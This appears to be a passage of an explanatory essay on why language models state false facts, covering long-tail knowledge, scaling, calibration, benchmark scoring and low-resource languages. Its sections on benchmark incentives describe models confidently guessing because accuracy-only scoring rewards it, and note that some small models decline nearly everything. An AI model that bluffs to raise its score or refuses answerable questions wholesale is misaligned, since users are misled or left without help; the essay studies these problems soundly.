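Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy depends on the number of relevant training documents. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of trivia questions that had about ten relevant documents, and more than 55 percent of those that had 10,000.

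The count of relevant documents is rough, since only a third of the 300 that the researchers read themselves contained enough information to answer the question. But people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions aren't simply harder. When the researchers retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters without the documents relevant to certain questions, its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many such documents.

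Larger models did better, including on rare facts. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. By extending this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, though their introduction mentions 10¹⁵. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 × 10¹² parameters, so matching people would take about 600 times as many by the lower figure and about 600,000 times as many by the higher one.

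Even the larger figure might be achievable within the century that the 2022 survey allowed. Training 10¹⁸ parameters on all 300 trillion tokens of public human text would take about 1.8 × 10³³ operations. If hardware keeps improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, the money that buys 10²⁶ operations today would buy 1.8 × 10³³ in about 50 years. But the estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters extrapolates nearly seven powers of ten beyond the largest model tested, so it deserves little trust.

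Collecting more web text helps less than one might expect, because different collections mostly repeat the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared how often the facts behind their questions appeared in five collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

A newer study is more encouraging about size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50. They then checked automatically whether the references were real and accurate. For 16 models with published sizes, they fitted

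quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, σ is again an S-shaped curve, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula explained 60 percent of the variation. Near the middle of the curve, ten times the parameters raised quality by about 0.22 within the Llama family, while ten times the publications raised it by about 0.08 across all the models. At those rates, a model about five times as large makes up for a topic that is a hundred times rarer. The test was fairly forgiving, however, since each model could choose the best-known works on an obscure topic.

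*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that accuracy on factual questions rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in model size, across models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. On the group of questions with the most room for improvement, the leading models scored only 22 to 28 percent.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that came before it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it. Two questions kept the original direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band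 played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. Reasoning let models recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The leading models' storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but their recall rates often differed by more than 25 points.

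Calderon and colleagues conclude that future gains may depend less on scaling than on helping models use what they have stored. That seems right for facts in Wikipedia, which developers probably include in the training data and may repeat there. It probably doesn't hold for facts that appear in only one local newspaper. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reasoning added only about two points, perhaps because the models had not stored many of the tested facts.

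### Why good prediction produces false statements

Rarity explains which facts a model gets wrong, but not why it answers instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem partly to pretraining. Their argument links generating statements to classifying them. One can turn any language model into a classifier by having it accept the statements to which it gives a high probability and reject the rest. If it classifies badly, it must also generate errors:

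error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Half the statements in the classification test are true and half are random errors. The model accepts a statement if it assigns that statement a probability above 1/|E|.

Suppose a model has to give the birthday of somebody it knows nothing about. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all and is wrong about the true statements, which make up half the test. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, also 99.7 percent.

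The share of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how often a model will be asked about a fact missing from that text. This follows from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much remains unseen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a large sample appear exactly once, about 20 percent of the birthdays mentioned in further text will belong to people who were not in the sample. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts small allowances for chance, so with 100 million training examples and a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0), it guarantees an error rate of at least 18 percent.

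This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so making a model larger doesn't remove it. A model that always answers "I don't know" can avoid the bound, but only by being badly calibrated, and pretraining pushes models toward good calibration because that lowers the loss. This is an exception to the idea that better prediction brings the abilities people want. But it applies only to pretrained models, and later training can teach a model to abstain.

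Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They pointed out that it does not explain errors about facts that appear more than once, such as the details of published articles, which websites and other articles often repeat. Yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such details. The results of Smith and colleagues fit that explanation, because larger models recalled references more accurately. Scale can therefore help with facts that the text repeats, but facts that appear once or never need another remedy.

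### What a guess is worth

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward the opposite. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

which is better than abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

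| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday can raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

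*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, tested how scoring rules affect the results of models that abstain when unsure. Four leading models answered the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard in which the model produced two answers and abstained if they disagreed. By calculation from the published scores, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 to 14 percent of all questions and its right answers from 49 to 42 percent. Ordinary accuracy counts only right answers, so the more trustworthy version scores lower. When the question stated a penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

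### Error rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. Its questions cover six areas, including law, health and software engineering. A model's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13.

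The best net score has since risen to 67, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The real improvement is probably larger, because Artificial Analysis removed questions in October that had become too easy. Fable 5.2 answers 79 percent of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12 percent wrong and leave about 9 percent unanswered or only partly answered. When it doesn't give the right answer, it is therefore confidently wrong more than half the time, which is too often for people to rely on it without checking.

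By contrast, when Google's Gemini 4 models don't answer a question correctly, they give a wrong answer only 4 percent of the time, and nearly all their other responses are refusals or partial answers. But their net scores are no higher than 64, so they can't be answering more than about 65 percent of the questions correctly. A model that combined Fable's higher accuracy with Gemini's lower rate of wrong answers on the remaining questions would be right 79 percent of the time and wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

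A model doesn't have to be large to decline questions it can't answer. LFM3-1.7B, with under two billion parameters, ranks third on the same measure, at 8 percent. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed a model with about a billion parameters as having the lowest rate, 1 percent. A very small model may do well partly because it declines nearly everything. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Google's smaller Gemma models made up answers to 89 to 97 percent of the obscure questions whose answers they didn't know, compared with 3 to 28 percent for Anthropic's models. The differences between companies suggest that training matters a great deal.

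Increasing model size reduces some kinds of error much more than others. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), models with 8 to 32 billion parameters misidentified the subject of a question 54.75 percent of the time, compared with 11.91 percent for larger commercial models. Errors in specific details fell by only about 25 percent.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on coding requests that nobody could fulfil. For requests that are impossible in theory, the share of made-up answers fell from 84 percent in the smallest models to 32 percent in the largest. But when a request named a software package that sounded real but didn't exist, the largest models still answered as if it did 85 percent of the time. In the cleanest comparison, two open models from OpenAI that differed in size but had much the same training recipe both made up answers 46 percent of the time overall.

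Long answers give a model more chances to go wrong. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that larger models make fewer errors at the start of an answer, but that their error rate then rises faster relative to where it started. The title makes this sound worse than it is. If a small model's error rate rises from 30 to 36 percent and a large model's from 5 to 10 percent, the large model's relative increase is five times as large, but it still makes far fewer errors.

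Models need to memorise less when they can look facts up. Kandpal and colleagues gave models of up to 20 billion parameters three Wikipedia paragraphs found by a keyword search. Accuracy improved at every level of rarity, and most for the rarest facts. Such retrieval already existed in 2020, so a supporter of scaling can count it as scale in the broad sense. Retrieval works only if somebody has written the fact down and the search finds it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that some questions have no available answer, whatever the model's size or search tools. When a search finds nothing, a model may still guess, because ordinary tests have rewarded guessing.

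### A proposed ceiling on reliability

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, published in July, argues that every task has a limit that no model can exceed:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output, in bits, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. Suppose a city's libraries close at 5, 6, 7 or 8 o'clock with equal probability, so the uncertainty is two bits. If the user mentions a district that rules out two of the four times, one bit remains and R* is 0.5. The proof uses a standard theorem that processing a message can't add information to it, so the limit holds for any design and any amount of compute.

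Majumdar divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into a part that extra context could remove and a part that is a matter of taste. Creative writing has both parts. Factual questions have only the first, so retrieval can eliminate their shortfall but scale can't.

The result depends on the assumption that the model's internal state contains nothing about the missing context beyond what is in the prompt. This is reasonable for a library's new opening hours or a user's preferences, but not for facts in the training text, which the model's parameters can store. Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as missing context, but a larger model can learn where Dante was born without being given it in the prompt. The theorem is therefore a good argument for giving models search tools and for asking users what they mean, but it has little bearing on the rare facts that Kandpal and colleagues studied. The ceiling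 is also hard to test because, as Majumdar acknowledges, nobody can observe it directly.

The obstacle to fixing factual errors depends on the fact. Compute helps a model store facts that its training text repeats. For facts that appear once or never, the obstacle is a lack of data, and search can fill much of that gap. Confident falsehoods come mainly from the training objective and from how people score models.

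An experiment could separate the effects of model size, scoring and how often a fact appears in the training text. Researchers could insert invented facts into the text once, ten times or a hundred times, leave others out, and train models of several sizes on it. Half of the models would then go through reinforcement learning that deducts nine points for a wrong answer, and the other half would get the usual scoring. If the larger models with the usual scoring learned to decline questions about the missing facts, scale would be enough to produce that behaviour. If models learned it only with the penalty, the obstacle would be the usual training objective.

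### How unevenly the text is divided

When a language has little text, almost every fact is rare in the training data. English made up 93 percent of the words in GPT-3's training text. BLOOM's developers deliberately covered 46 languages, but Kandpal and colleagues found that 490 gigabytes of its 1.6-terabyte training collection, or about 31 percent, were in English. In Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, more than 40 percent of pages are in English and only about 0.2 percent are in Hindi, which has around 600 million speakers. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers and a far smaller share than Hindi.

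Hoffmann's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of having little text. With the 2024 constants, the data penalty is 0.59 for a model trained on 5 billion tokens and 0.08 for one trained on 1.4 trillion. Adding parameters doesn't reduce this penalty. Majumdar derives a version of the law in which only the scarcer resource, parameters or data, limits performance, so a larger model would barely help with a language that has little text. Neither formula accounts for what a model can carry over from other languages.

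Models score much better on translated tests than such a calculation would suggest. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave scores in 27 languages on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge. GPT-4 scored 85.5 percent in English, 78.5 in Swahili and 62.0 in Telugu. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI used professional translations and reported that the reasoning model scored about 90 percent in French and 81 in Yoruba. The gap between those two languages was about 10 points for that model but about 21 for the faster model, which answers without long reasoning.

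The gap between languages on this test must eventually narrow, because scores on MMLU can't rise above about 93 percent. GPT-5 was about 3 points below that ceiling in French and about 12 points below it in Yoruba, still roughly four times as far. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4 in its training methods, so the improvement isn't evidence for scale in the narrow sense.

A translated American test also can't show whether a model knows what its users ask about. MultiLoKo, the test that DeepSeek ran on its base models, has questions about local subjects in 31 languages. Its developers found in 2025 that replacing these with questions translated from English could change a leading model's score in a language by more than 20 points.

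### How far other languages help

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured transfer between languages in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training on one language improved performance on another most when the two shared a script or belonged to the same family. Adding languages also left less of the model's capacity for each one. Covering twice as many languages without doing worse on any of them takes about 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much text in total.

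When the number of languages doubles, each one needs only 83 percent as much text of its own. After three doublings, say from 50 to 400 languages, each would need about 57 percent as much. The model would need to be only 1.6 times as large, so compute is not the main difficulty. But a language that has a thousandth of the text it needs would still have far too little after a 43 percent reduction.

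An earlier study by Chang, Arnett and colleagues, *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), tested much smaller models on about 250 languages. At best, adding text from other languages helped a language with little text about as much as a 33 percent increase in its own text. These studies measured how well models predict text. Knowledge and reasoning may transfer between languages more easily than vocabulary and grammar, which would explain why GPT-5 did so well in Yoruba on questions about physics or law.

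### Translated text and recorded speech

Supporters of scaling can reply that translation can supply the missing text. In 2025, Wang and colleagues translated a collection of English educational web pages into nine languages, including Swahili and Welsh, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the translations. On reasoning tests in those languages, it matched or outperformed models of similar size that had trained on about ten times as much data.

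That is good evidence that translation can spread general knowledge. However, the translator must already handle the language, and its errors become part of the training text. Translated pages also cover what English speakers write about, so they add little about Yoruba law or local news.

Speech is a more promising source of new information. In November 2025 Meta released a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages. It gets fewer than 10 percent of characters wrong in 78 percent of them. At 150 words a minute, a radio station that broadcasts 12 hours of talk a day would produce about 100 million words in two and a half years. Judging by the BabyLM results, this would be plenty for learning grammar, but it is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens from which models learn facts. Speech recognition is also likely to be least accurate in the languages with the least text, where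 transcripts would be most useful.

The main obstacle for small languages is therefore a lack of data. Models that learned from as little text as people do would remove this obstacle. Enough good translations and recordings might also remove it, and this approach uses methods that mostly existed by mid-2022.

Researchers could test this on a language that has plenty of text. They could cut the French part of a training collection to 100 million words, keep all the English, and train models of increasing size. Some models would get only the reduced French text, while others would also get machine translations or transcribed French radio. French speakers would compare them all with a model trained on the full French text, using questions about France that were not translated from English. If the largest model with only the reduced text matched it, scale in the narrow sense would be enough.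 If only the models with added translations or speech matched it, the problem would be a lack of data, and developers would know which kind to collect.
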